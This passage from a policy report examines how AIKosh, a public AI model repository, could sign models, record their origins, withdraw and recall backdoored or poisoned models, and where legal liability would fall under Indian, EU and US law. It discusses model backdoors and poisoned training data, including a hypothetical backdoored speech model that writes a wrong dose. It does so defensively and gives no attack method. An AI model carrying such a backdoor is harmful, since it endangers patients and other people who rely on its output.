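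ML-DSA comes in three strengths. Hayden-IO (2026), a Sigstore developer, reports that cryptographers generally consider the lowest sufficient and that the higher ones are mainly for special cases such as government requirements. A state host should therefore check which one its own rules require before it builds a signing system. US rules for national security systems require post-quantum algorithms in new products from January 2027 and for all uses by the end of 2031.

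*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so it does not show whether model signatures are affected.

A host that keeps its own copies could change signature algorithms easily. ML-DSA signatures are a few kilobytes rather than a few dozen bytes, which is still negligible beside a model of many gigabytes. AIKosh could re-sign all its models in an afternoon, provided it could still trust the old signatures at that point. Getting new signatures from every contributor would take longer, because some of the engineers who made the original ones will have changed jobs.

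## Records of origin and the withdrawal of bad releases

A signature identifies who released a model but not what went into it. That information matters most when something goes wrong. If AIKosh discovers that one of its speech datasets is poisoned, it needs to know which models were trained on it and who has downloaded those models.

### Build records and SLSA levels

Software developers can record a program's origin in an attestation, a signed statement about how somebody made or checked it. An attestation in in-toto, a common format, consists mainly of the files' hashes, the type of claim, and the claim itself. For example, a company's build service might record that it made the files with these hashes from version 2.1 of a project's source code.

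An attestation, or record of origin, is only as trustworthy as whoever produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades attestations by how hard they would be to fake. It was designed for ordinary software, which is built by turning source code into a finished program. For a model, the nearest equivalent to that build step is training.

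| SLSA build level | What it requires | Equivalent for the Marathi speech model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The university publishes only the model |
| 1 | A record of how the developer built the software, which may be unsigned | The lab writes down its data, code and settings |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | A cloud training service records what it ran |
| 3 | The service also isolates each build and keeps its signing key away from the developer's code | The lab's training code can't alter the service's record |

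A university that trains models on its own computers can reach only level 1, which is still useful because an honest record helps people find mistakes. To reach level 2, it would need a training service that produces the records. AIKosh's online notebooks could do this for small models if AIKosh produced and signed a record of which dataset versions each notebook loaded.

Even level 3 offers less assurance for models than for ordinary software. With some programs, a user can repeat the build and check that the hash matches. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody can reproduce a trained model bit for bit. Users therefore can't tell from its hash whether the training described in the attestation produced it, and have to trust the training service.

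They also argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent a model's ancestry, because a model may have several parents from different organisations. That claim seems slightly too strong, since an attestation can list many inputs. The harder problem is that each parent needs its own record, which its developer may never have made.

### A bill of materials for the Marathi model

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a form that computers can read. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in other countries, names SPDX and CycloneDX as the two widely used formats. Both now cover AI models as well as ordinary software. A publisher can use CycloneDX to list a component's ancestors and SPDX to state that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset.

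This simplified example uses made-up names and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Example | Status | What AIKosh could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash 7c1e | Verifiable | Hash the file again |
| Producer | The university's language lab | Verifiable | Check the signature and registration |
| Parent model | Open Speech Base 2, hash 51d0 | Partly verifiable | Compare the two models' weights |
| Training data | Marathi Voices 3, hash c8a4 | Mostly declared | Confirm that this dataset exists, but not that the lab used it |
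| Other training data | None | Declared | Nothing |
| Training code | Version b72f on GitHub | Mostly declared | Confirm that this code exists, but not that the lab ran it |
| Accuracy | 89% of words correct on a public test | Verifiable | Repeat the test |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Partly verifiable | Read the parent's licence and the datasets' licences |

If the lab had used a training service at SLSA level 2 or 3, AIKosh could also check the service's signed record of the code and data.

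For poisoning, the most important entry is probably "Other training data: None", and AIKosh can't check it. A dishonest contributor would leave out the poisoned dataset. But if an honest contributor listed a dataset that was later found to be poisoned, AIKosh could search for every model whose record lists it. A false entry could also give AIKosh grounds to remove a contributor.

Some entries will be blank, since the lab may not know what data the parent model was trained on. CISA wants authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. It also wants them to issue a new bill of materials for each software version and promptly correct any errors they find.

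### What governments ask for

Governments have published a good deal of advice on these records, but none of the main documents legally binds a public repository.

The guidance closest to AIKosh is *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025) from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, which belongs to the same ministry as AIKosh. The guidelines list 19 minimum entries for an AI bill of materials, including the developer, datasets, known vulnerabilities and environmental impact. They include an entry for a digital signature but no separate entry for a parent model or a file hash. They also recommend keeping a history of retraining and modifications. However, a bill could contain all 19 entries and still not help a host find models derived from a bad one.

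*CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), an analysis by the Indian law firm AZB & Partners, describes the guidelines as voluntary and not legally binding, although some of their wording sounds mandatory. Suppliers "must" provide a bill of materials with every AI product they sell to government, and public bodies "must" maintain one for every AI system they use, buy or develop.

The guidelines also don't mention repositories that offer models to the public. Their clearest effect on AIKosh is indirect. A ministry that downloads and uses the Marathi model should have a bill of materials for it, but AIKosh's manual has no upload step for the university to supply one.

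In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements that would be more useful in a recall. It includes the hash of the weights, the model that a developer fine-tuned and any known derivatives. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), it also covers where datasets came from and how sensitive they are. The elements are not mandatory, and India and South Korea are not members of the G7.

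Agencies from both countries did co-author CISA's July document, which covers all software and refers readers to the G7 list for AI. It doesn't create new requirements either. The two lists differ slightly on producers. The G7 allows several for one model, whereas CISA wants only one for each component. The university can satisfy both by listing the parent model separately, with its own producer.

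The US National Security Agency and its partners published *AI Data Security* in May 2025. The guidance covers the data supply chain, poisoned data and data drift, in which the data a model receives in use come to differ from its training data. The text on the FBI's website recommends practices including digital signatures, secure storage and tracking where data came from. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) counts ten recommendations, mainly for government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) says the main audience is organisations that use AI in their operations. The guidance is therefore more relevant to a ministry that downloads from AIKosh than to AIKosh as a host.

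NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends documenting data, system design and model development, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026).

### Security levels for package repositories

Package repositories, from which developers download ready-made pieces of software, have dealt with stolen accounts and look-alike names for much longer than AI hubs have. *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) draws on some of that experience to define four levels of security. CISA and the Open Source Security Foundation published the framework together, and CISA (2024) describes the levels as voluntary.

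A repository at level 0 has very little security. Level 1 is basic security, which every repository should at least be working towards. Level 2 is moderate, and level 3 is advanced and "more aspirational", especially for smaller repositories. The authors wrote the levels for ordinary software, but most of the measures would also suit an AI repository. This table compares some of them with AIKosh's published documents:

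| Level | Measure | What AIKosh describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong multi-factor login, with more than codes sent to a phone | Login with a phone number and a one-time code |
| 1 | Access keys limited to particular packages | Personal keys, with no such limit mentioned |
| 1 | Protection against look-alike names | Unique titles and checks on organisations |
| 1 | A policy that protects researchers who report security flaws | None in its terms, manual or privacy policy |
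| 1 | A way to download an exact version | Yes, for datasets |
| 2 | Separate roles for managing users and publishing | Yes |
| 2 | No replacement of a published version or reuse of a deleted name | A new version after each edit to the files, but no rule on deleted names |
| 2 | A way to report malicious packages on the site and through software | A general complaints form |
| 2 | Malware detection | A "security" check that it doesn't explain |
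| 3 | Records of how developers built each package | None |
| 3 | Regular security reviews of the repository | None |
| 3 | A public log of events | None |
| 3 | Warnings about malicious packages that software can read | None |

AIKosh may have measures that its public documents don't describe. For instance, the manual mentions multi-factor authentication in general terms, but its login instructions show only the phone code. Based on the published evidence, AIKosh has some level 2 features but doesn't clearly meet all of level 1.

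The missing policy for researchers would be easy to add. AIKosh's terms forbid people to monitor or copy its content with automatic software without IndiaAI's written consent, so a researcher who wanted to scan every model there, as Düzgün did on Hugging Face, would have to ask first. AIKosh has good reason to limit automated traffic, but it could get some of its scanning done for free by giving standing permission for security research and promising not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.

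### From a report to a takedown

Suppose an engineer at a state ministry notices that the Marathi speech model sometimes writes sentences nobody said, and she suspects a backdoor. She can complain on AIKosh's website, through its helpline or by email. The website gives her a ticket number, which she can use to follow the case and reply if the answer doesn't satisfy her. According to the terms, the platform's community can also flag content.

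AIKosh's complaints form is for any concern or feedback, so somebody has to recognise a report of malicious code as urgent. The manual gives no deadline for this. AIKosh does have deadlines for requests to download restricted files, which are less urgent. If a contributor hasn't answered after five days, the user can appeal, and after another five days the request goes to AIKosh's support team. A report of malicious code should reach a specialist within hours.

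AIKosh also publishes a procedure for handling comments that break its discussion rules, but no similar procedure for contributors who upload harmful models. Under the discussion rules in its *Privacy Policy*, a first violation leads to a warning and removal of the comment, a second to a seven-day suspension from discussions, and a third to a permanent ban from them.

Either the university or AIKosh can withdraw the Marathi model. AIKosh's terms don't mention backdoors or poisoned data, but they forbid harmful and misleading content, which presumably covers both.

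Immediately deleting a reported model is often a poor first response because investigators need the files, and the report may be wrong. A rival could even make a false report to get the model taken down. AIKosh already lets contributors switch a published model from open to private, after which only the contributor can download it. If AIKosh's staff used the same setting, they could stop new downloads within minutes and easily restore the model if they found nothing wrong.

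If the report is correct and AIKosh withdraws the model, it should still keep a page under the model's name. The page should give the hashes of the bad files, the reason for the withdrawal and advice for people who have copies. Otherwise, someone who finds the model on an office computer a year later and looks it up will see only that it is gone. Keeping the page would also stop anyone else from taking the name.

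### Why a warning on the page is not enough

A warning on a model's page may not reach people who already use the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, examined 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI had publicly flagged by January 2026. They searched public code on GitHub and in Hugging Face Spaces for the models' names, and looked for other models whose publishers had named a flagged model as the parent.

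| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models, with 22,963 downloads |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

One of the flagged models classifies text as positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 GitHub projects and 82 Spaces, and other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 further models.

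The 5,040 projects weren't necessarily running malware. A flag from Protect AI doesn't imply malicious intent, and the most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face made for testing software. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, a model's name in a project's code doesn't prove that anyone has loaded the model. On the other hand, the search missed private code and derived models whose publishers hadn't named a parent.

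The findings on developers' habits are more worrying, because checks of a model's hash or origin were evidently rare. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that mentioned flagged models, leaving out test files, and none of the patterns included such a check. The method could have missed a few careful developers, since it looked only for common patterns.

They also found 533 places where code loaded a model flagged for unsafe pickle files without an explicit safeguard. In 261 of these, the developer had omitted or turned off an available safeguard. Some of this code may still be safe, because recent versions of PyTorch block many dangerous pickles by default.

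Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot check the components of ordinary software projects against published security warnings and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models. A developer who chose a model before Protect AI flagged it might never return to its page and see the warning.

### Telling people who have a copy

AIKosh can contact users directly more easily than most hubs, because users must register and its terms let contributors see who has downloaded an artefact. After a withdrawal, the university could write to everyone who had downloaded the Marathi model.

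The privacy risk is considerable. A list of downloads might reveal that a hospital is studying a particular disease, that a start-up is about to enter a new market or that a journalist is investigating the police. The university would receive this information even if its model never had a problem. AIKosh's terms limit use of the information to "usage insight and potential follow-up", but AIKosh takes no responsibility for how contributors interpret or use it.

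AIKosh could keep the names of people who download files to itself and send them warnings directly. This would provide most of the benefit of sharing the names with contributors, with much less loss of privacy. AIKosh's privacy policy already allows it to use personal data for security alerts. Contributors would see only the number of downloads, unless a user chose to share more. For restricted files, the contributor would still need to know who was asking for access.

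Direct warnings will miss some people. A user may have passed the model to colleagues or changed jobs since downloading it. If the files are on Hugging Face, AIKosh's records may show only that someone followed a link. When a user closes an account, AIKosh promises to make reasonable efforts to delete their information within 90 days, which protects privacy but removes a way to reach them.

AIKosh could reach some of these people by publishing a list of the hashes of all withdrawn files. Software that loads models could regularly fetch the whole list and refuse to open any file on it. This would work for renamed copies and for people who had never visited AIKosh. Each computer would compare the hashes itself, so AIKosh wouldn't learn which models anyone had. AIKosh would need to sign the list, or an attacker could add good models to it or remove bad ones.

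A hash list doesn't include instructions on what to do next. CERT-In recommends that suppliers who discover a security problem publish a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, a notice in a standard format that labels a product "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation". AIKosh could mark the Marathi model as under investigation on the day it stopped downloads, then update the notice when it had an answer. A ministry with a bill of materials for each of its systems could automatically check them against the notice.

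### Recalling derived models

Changing even one weight gives a model file a new hash, so a hash list won't identify models that developers have made from a withdrawn one. Whether those models are also dangerous depends on what was wrong with the original:

| Problem | What users of the original should do | Risk to derived models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in a model file | Check every machine that opened the file and replace passwords stored there | Usually low if the developer saved the weights in a new file, but the developer's machine may be infected |
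| Backdoor in the weights | Stop using the model and review important past results | High, because a backdoor can survive fine-tuning |
| Poisoned dataset | Stop training on the dataset | Any model trained on it may misbehave |
| Records altered by mistake | Replace them with the correct version | Depends on how much the records affected training |

This is another reason for caution about the 419 derived models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. Protect AI had flagged only 43 of them. Of the 24 models derived from the popular text classifier, four had switched to safetensors. The others still used a format that can carry code, but they didn't necessarily contain the code for which Protect AI had flagged the original.

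To find derived models, a host needs records of their parents. AIKosh already lets contributors add links between artefacts, but these links are voluntary and unverified. If AIKosh required contributors to name every parent and dataset they knew of, it could trace a poisoned dataset to the models trained on it, and then to the models fine-tuned from those.

Some contributors would forget to name a parent model, and a few would hide one. AIKosh could look for missing links by comparing a withdrawn model's weights with those of other models of the same design. It has few enough models to do this for its whole collection.

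A few popular parent models are likely to account for much of the work of investigating. In the study, four flagged models together had 206 fine-tuned descendants, about half of the total. The host should first check whether anyone has built on the withdrawn model, because a bad model with 100 descendants needs a much larger investigation than one with none.

AIKosh shouldn't delete every descendant automatically, since some may be harmless and people may depend on them. For a serious backdoor, it could stop new downloads and ask each contributor to test the model or retrain it from a clean parent. For a less serious problem, a warning on the page and a message to users might be enough while the contributor investigates.

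Many descendants will never appear on AIKosh. A company may fine-tune the Marathi model privately and sell a transcription service to a court, which may not know that the service is built on that model. AIKosh can warn the company if the company downloaded the model, but only the company can tell the court, unless the court required a bill of materials when it bought the service.

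## Who is liable when a public host distributes a harmful artefact

Withdrawing a bad model doesn't compensate anyone it has already hurt. Suppose a private hospital in Mumbai downloads the Marathi speech model from AIKosh and uses it to turn doctors' dictation into prescriptions. Neither the hospital nor the university in Pune knows that an attacker broke into the university's lab and planted a backdoor in the model before the engineer uploaded it. The model writes a prescription for ten times the dictated dose. A nurse gives the patient that dose, and it permanently damages his kidneys.

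The patient could sue the attacker, the university that contributed the model, AIKosh as its host, or the hospital. The attacker is most to blame but may never be identified. The hospital is the easiest to sue because it treated him, chose the model and let the prescription through unchecked. If it has to pay, it will probably try to recover some of the money from the university or AIKosh.

Wherever he sues, he has to connect his injury to the backdoor. Speech models make many mistakes without a backdoor, and the university could argue that this was one of them. The hospital's logs and the exact files it downloaded would help him, but a reconstructed trigger that reliably produces the wrong dose would help him more.

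No court in India, the European Union or the United States appears to have ruled on a backdoored model from a public repository. Judges would have to rely on general statutes and older cases about lighthouses, aircraft and vaccines.

### AIKosh's terms of use

AIKosh tries to shift nearly all of the risk to the hospital through its terms of use. It offers files "as is", with no promise that they are free of viruses. The terms make the hospital solely responsible for any damage from downloading them and require it to release the Government of India from liability.

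The hospital also agrees to indemnify AIKosh, which means paying for claims that arise from the hospital's use of the service. If the patient sued AIKosh and won, AIKosh could ask the hospital to cover the amount. The university made the same promise for the content it posted, so AIKosh could try to recover the money from the university instead.

AIKosh's clause on damages excludes indirect, incidental, consequential, punitive and similar losses, "whether or not due to the fault or negligence of the company". It doesn't mention direct losses, which might include the cost of cleaning an infected computer. AIKosh would have to rely on its broader clauses to avoid paying for those. The phrase "the company" is odd in a government document, which suggests that somebody adapted the clause from a business's terms.

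The terms don't bind the patient, who never used AIKosh or agreed to them. They mainly affect how the hospital, the university and AIKosh divide the cost.

Indian courts can also refuse to enforce very one-sided terms. In *Central Inland Water Transport v. Brojo Nath Ganguly* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let a state-owned company dismiss permanent staff with three months' notice. The employees had no real power to negotiate. A hospital can't negotiate with AIKosh either, but it could get a model elsewhere. No court seems to have applied the ruling's reasoning to a free government website.

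### India's safe harbour for intermediaries

AIKosh might avoid liability for the model under a general exemption for services that handle other people's data. India's parliament created this exemption in 2008 by amending the Information Technology Act, according to PRS India's *Rules and Regulations Review*. *Safe Harbour and Content Moderation Regulation in India* (2023) describes these services, which the act calls intermediaries, as entities that receive, store or transmit third-party content, or provide any service relating to it. That description is broad enough to cover AIKosh when it distributes the university's model. The act also defines information to include software and databases, so the model probably counts as information.

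*Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* exempts an intermediary from liability if it only provides access to a communication system, or if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify the information. In both cases it must also observe due diligence and follow the government's guidelines. It loses the exemption if it takes part in the unlawful act, or if it learns of unlawful material and fails to remove it quickly.

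AIKosh calculates quality scores and runs notebooks as well as providing access, so it would probably have to show that it doesn't select or modify the information. Its staff approve every artefact before it goes live, and the patient's lawyer would argue that this is selection.

AIKosh could reply that the university chose what to upload and the staff only confirmed that the submission was complete and eligible. Its statement that it doesn't actively pre-screen content would help this argument. So would *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), in which the Delhi High Court accepted that automatically changing the format of users' songs and adding advertisements didn't count as modifying them for this purpose. But a person approving each upload is different from a program converting files. No Indian court appears to have decided whether approving an upload in advance counts as selecting it.

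The due diligence condition gives hosts a reason to check what they distribute. Under the current rules, intermediaries must make reasonable efforts to keep out several kinds of content, including viruses and other code designed to disrupt computers. NeGD's *The Information Technology Act 2000*, a guide from a government digital agency, notes that an intermediary that fails to observe due diligence loses its exemption. A host that never scanned for malware might therefore be more exposed to liability than one that did. The rules don't mention backdoors in model weights, and a model that writes the wrong dose doesn't obviously disrupt a computer.

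In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court interpreted "actual knowledge" narrowly, to mean a court order or a notice from the government. An email from a researcher might therefore not end the exemption, but a notice from CERT-In probably would. The host must then remove the material without damaging the evidence, which is another reason to make a suspect model private instead of deleting it.

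Losing the exemption wouldn't make AIKosh liable automatically. The patient would still have to prove that it had been negligent.

### Suing the Indian state for negligence

A claimant would first have to work out whom to sue. AIKosh's terms place IndiaAI under the ministry, but its privacy policy describes IndiaAI as an independent business division of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company set up by the ministry. A careful lawyer would name both the company and the Union of India as defendants.

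The government might claim sovereign immunity, a rule that protects the state from some lawsuits. Article 300 of India's constitution lets people sue the government in broadly the same kinds of case in which they could have sued the East India Company, and courts have been working out the scope of that liability for more than 150 years.

In *State of Rajasthan v. Vidhyawati* (1962), India's Supreme Court held a state liable after a government driver carelessly killed a pedestrian. Three years later, in *Kasturi Lal v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, it refused compensation to a merchant after the police seized his gold and a head constable stole it, because it treated seizure by the police as a sovereign power. In *N. Nagendra Rao v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (1994), the court held a state liable for goods that officials had seized and allowed to spoil, and confined immunity to core functions such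 as defence and the administration of justice. The court has never formally overruled *Kasturi Lal*, but its later approach gives the state much narrower immunity.

Distributing AI models is hardly a core function of the state, since private companies do it too, so a defence based on immunity alone would probably fail. The patient would find it harder to establish that AIKosh owed a duty to someone who had never heard of it, and what a reasonable host would have done.

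Liability may depend on the kind of harmful file. Commercial hubs routinely scan for malware, so a public host that didn't would have trouble explaining why. But nobody has published a tested backdoor detector for speech models like the one from Pune, so a court is unlikely to find AIKosh negligent for not running one, unless there had been some other warning sign.

The patient has a more familiar claim against the hospital. Paying patients in India can bring complaints about medical care to consumer commissions, and he could argue that somebody should have checked the prescription against the doctor's dictation. A product liability claim against the university would be less certain, because India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 defines a product as something in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state" made for trade or commerce, and a free file of weights fits that definition poorly.

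### The European hosting exemption

Now suppose that the hospital, the university and the public repository are all in one EU country. Four EU laws could matter, but only the last of them gives the patient a claim for compensation:

| Law | What it governs | Free public repositories | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Online intermediaries | Exempt from liability for content they don't know is illegal, if the act covers them | Fully in force since February 2024 |
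| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products | Hosting alone doesn't count as supplying a product | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act | Safety of AI systems and models | No specific role for hosts, and exceptions for open components | In stages, some of them delayed |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation without proof of fault | Exception for non-commercial open-source software | Products first supplied after 8 December 2026 |

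Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host isn't liable for illegal content a user stores with it, as long as it doesn't know about the content. When somebody claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it has to act quickly. A host should therefore be protected if it stores a model with a well-hidden backdoor, until someone reports the backdoor.

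The host can lose this protection if it takes too active a part. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace couldn't rely on an earlier version of the exemption for offers it had helped to present or promote. A repository that features the Marathi model on its home page may therefore be more likely to lose the protection than one that only stores it.

A state repository may not qualify for the exemption. Under EU law, the exemption covers online services normally provided for remuneration, and a ministry that gives away models at taxpayers' expense may not fit that definition. If it doesn't, national law would determine when the state is liable. No EU court appears to have settled the point for a public AI repository.

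In *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023), the best-known scholarship on hubs as intermediaries, Gorwa and Veale study Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model site Civitai. They argue that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act both largely overlook such hubs. The heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and even GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in August 2023. The number of users is a poor measure of a hub's importance because a model can affect far more people than visit the hub.

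Gorwa and Veale explain why ordinary rules for online content fit AI models poorly. A model is a tool, but it may also contain content, such as a photograph it has memorised. They think that if users can easily retrieve an illegal image from a model, the law could treat the model's host as hosting the image.

For models as tools, they describe three things a host could judge: what the developer intended, how people have misused the model, and what it could be used for. These resemble the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability, which doesn't require fault. The Marathi model would pass a test of intent, because the university meant no harm. A standard based on knowledge would apply only after somebody had noticed the backdoor. Strict liability would cover the first victim too, but it would make the host responsible for a danger it might have been unable to find.

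### Open components in EU safety law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. According to its introductory recitals, which explain the law but don't create duties, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. A host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. A public body's supply doesn't become commercial merely because it charges enough to cover its costs.

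A public host might still be an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Hosting can count as support, but a steward must also play a main role in keeping the software viable. A ministry that maintains its own translation model could well qualify, while one that only stores a university's model probably wouldn't. Stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers, mainly to have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. The act also exempts them from its administrative fines.

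The European Commission adopted guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't legally binding. The act's reporting duties started less than two months later (Center for Cybersecurity Policy, *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance*).

The act puts more responsibility on companies that build products from open components. A company that sold the hospital a dictation program based on the Marathi model would have to exercise due diligence over the model, for example by checking for known vulnerabilities or running further security tests. The act excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, so a program that recommended doses might fall under those rules instead.

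The AI Act takes a similar approach. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone supplies them for high-risk or otherwise regulated uses. It also excuses most suppliers of open components from signing a written agreement with the maker of a high-risk system. Gorwa and Veale, writing before the EU adopted the final text, considered whether hubs might be "distributors" under the act and warned that this would conflict with the hosting exemption. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that an amending package has since delayed a core part of the act.

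Neither safety law gives the patient compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had caused their injury. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. One difficulty is assigning responsibility among the many organisations that contribute to a system, which Jahangir discusses with an Italian member of the parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

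### Product liability from December 2026

The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It will apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. A model first supplied before then stays under the old rules, so a repository could hold models under each set of rules.

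Many EU countries will be late in writing the Product Liability Directive into national law. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three countries had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 had draft laws. Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The delay could matter more for a public host than for a company. When a state misses the deadline to implement an EU directive, people can rely on the directive's sufficiently clear parts against the state, but not against a private business.

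The directive covers the kind of injury the patient suffered, but it exempts open-source software developed or supplied non-commercially. If the university shared its model openly as part of its research, neither the university nor the repository would normally be liable under the directive.

However, the recitals to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* limit this exception by treating software as commercial if it is supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for anything beyond security, compatibility or interoperability. A European repository might therefore make a free download commercial if it gave contributors the names and email addresses of their downloaders, as AIKosh may do.

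Public funding doesn't guarantee an exemption either. The European Union's recitals list products made for a publicly funded service as an example of commercial supply. Courts will have to decide whether a state that distributes models to help its AI industry is engaging in commercial activity.

They will also have to decide what counts as software. The directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, but the recitals exclude information, such as the content of digital files. A poisoned dataset is therefore probably not a product, although a model trained on it may be. A file of weights with no code could be classed either way.

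A company that builds a commercial dictation program on the model is liable for the defect, even though the university isn't. A hospital that adapts the model for its own use might count as a manufacturer too, because the definition includes anyone who produces a product for themselves. A hospital that uses the model unchanged is more likely to face an ordinary claim for medical negligence.

If the model falls under the directive, several rules make the patient's case easier. He must normally prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he may need to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes him by blaming the attacker, and an "as is" clause like AIKosh's would have no effect against him.

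The manufacturer has two defences that are especially relevant to backdoors. The first is that the defect probably appeared after it supplied the product. If an attacker replaced the file later, a signature or hash from the time of release would be useful evidence. The second is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This could work for the cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable under their assumptions. It would be weak for a simple backdoor that an available scanner would have found, because the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude this second defence.

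A host can become liable for a model it didn't make. The directive treats the host as the manufacturer if it puts its own name on the model so that it appears to be the manufacturer, or if it substantially modifies the model. Converting a pickle file to safetensors probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification, but retraining the model to remove suspected backdoors might.

A distributor is liable only if it can't tell the injured person, within a month of being asked, who made or supplied the product. A host that checks its contributors' identities could easily answer, at least for contributors in the EU, so in this respect vetting contributors reduces its risk of liability.

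The patient may still be unable to get compensation from anyone under the directive. Countries may compensate people in that position through national schemes, which under the directive should preferably not use public money.

### Three US cases about government carelessness

If a US federal agency runs the repository, someone harmed by an artefact it distributes would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence where a private person would be liable under state law. They must first submit a claim to the agency, normally within two years. A judge hears the case without a jury and can't award punitive damages.

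The act exempts "discretionary functions", which are decisions that involve judgement about public policy. Three Supreme Court cases roughly indicate when a host could be liable.

*Indian Towing v. United States* (1955) began when a barge ran aground because a lighthouse had gone dark. The barge's owners blamed the Coast Guard for failing to check the light's batteries and wiring. The government argued that it couldn't be liable for a uniquely governmental activity, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that the Coast Guard had no duty to provide a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn people that it wasn't.

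*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire that started in the toilet of a Boeing 707 and killed 124 people. The victims' families and the airline blamed the government for certifying the aircraft without checking that the waste bin met fire safety rules. Aviation officials relied on manufacturers to follow the rules and checked only some of their work. The court held unanimously that the government wasn't liable, because deciding how much to inspect, with limited staff and money, was a policy choice.

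*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) concerned a two-month-old boy who caught polio from an oral vaccine and was left almost completely paralysed. His family alleged that one agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving required test data, and that another had approved a batch that didn't meet safety standards. The court unanimously allowed the case to continue because an official who must follow a specific rule has no discretion for the law to protect. The family still had to prove its allegations before the government could be held liable.

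Applied to a repository, the cases suggest these results:

| What the agency did | Closest case | Could the patient's claim continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Announced that it scanned every model, then failed to notice that its scanner had stopped | *Indian Towing* | Probably |
| Decided to test one model in 20 because it had few specialists | *Varig* | Probably not |
| Published a model without a scan that its own rules required | *Berkovitz* | Yes, if the rule left no choice |

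*Indian Towing* isn't a perfect fit because the sailors relied on the light directly, whereas the patient probably didn't know the repository existed. Many states nevertheless let a person recover for a physical injury from someone who undertook a safety task carelessly if a third party, here the hospital, relied on that work.

Two other parts of the act could defeat the patient's claim. The act bars claims for misrepresentation, so the government would try to argue that the case is about a false statement that the model was safe. Courts have applied that exception mostly to financial losses, which would favour a patient with a physical injury. The act also doesn't make the government liable for the negligence of independent contractors, and an agency might well hire one to run its repository.

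### Section 230 and other people's models

A US host might also rely on section 230 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith.

Congress passed section 230 in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). In that case, a New York court held that an online service could be liable for a user's defamatory message partly because it moderated its message boards. A competitor that didn't moderate had escaped liability four years earlier. The two rulings gave services a reason not to check what users posted, and section 230 removed that reason.

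If this protection would make a private hub immune, it would probably cover a federal host too, because the Tort Claims Act makes the government liable only where a private person in the same position would be.

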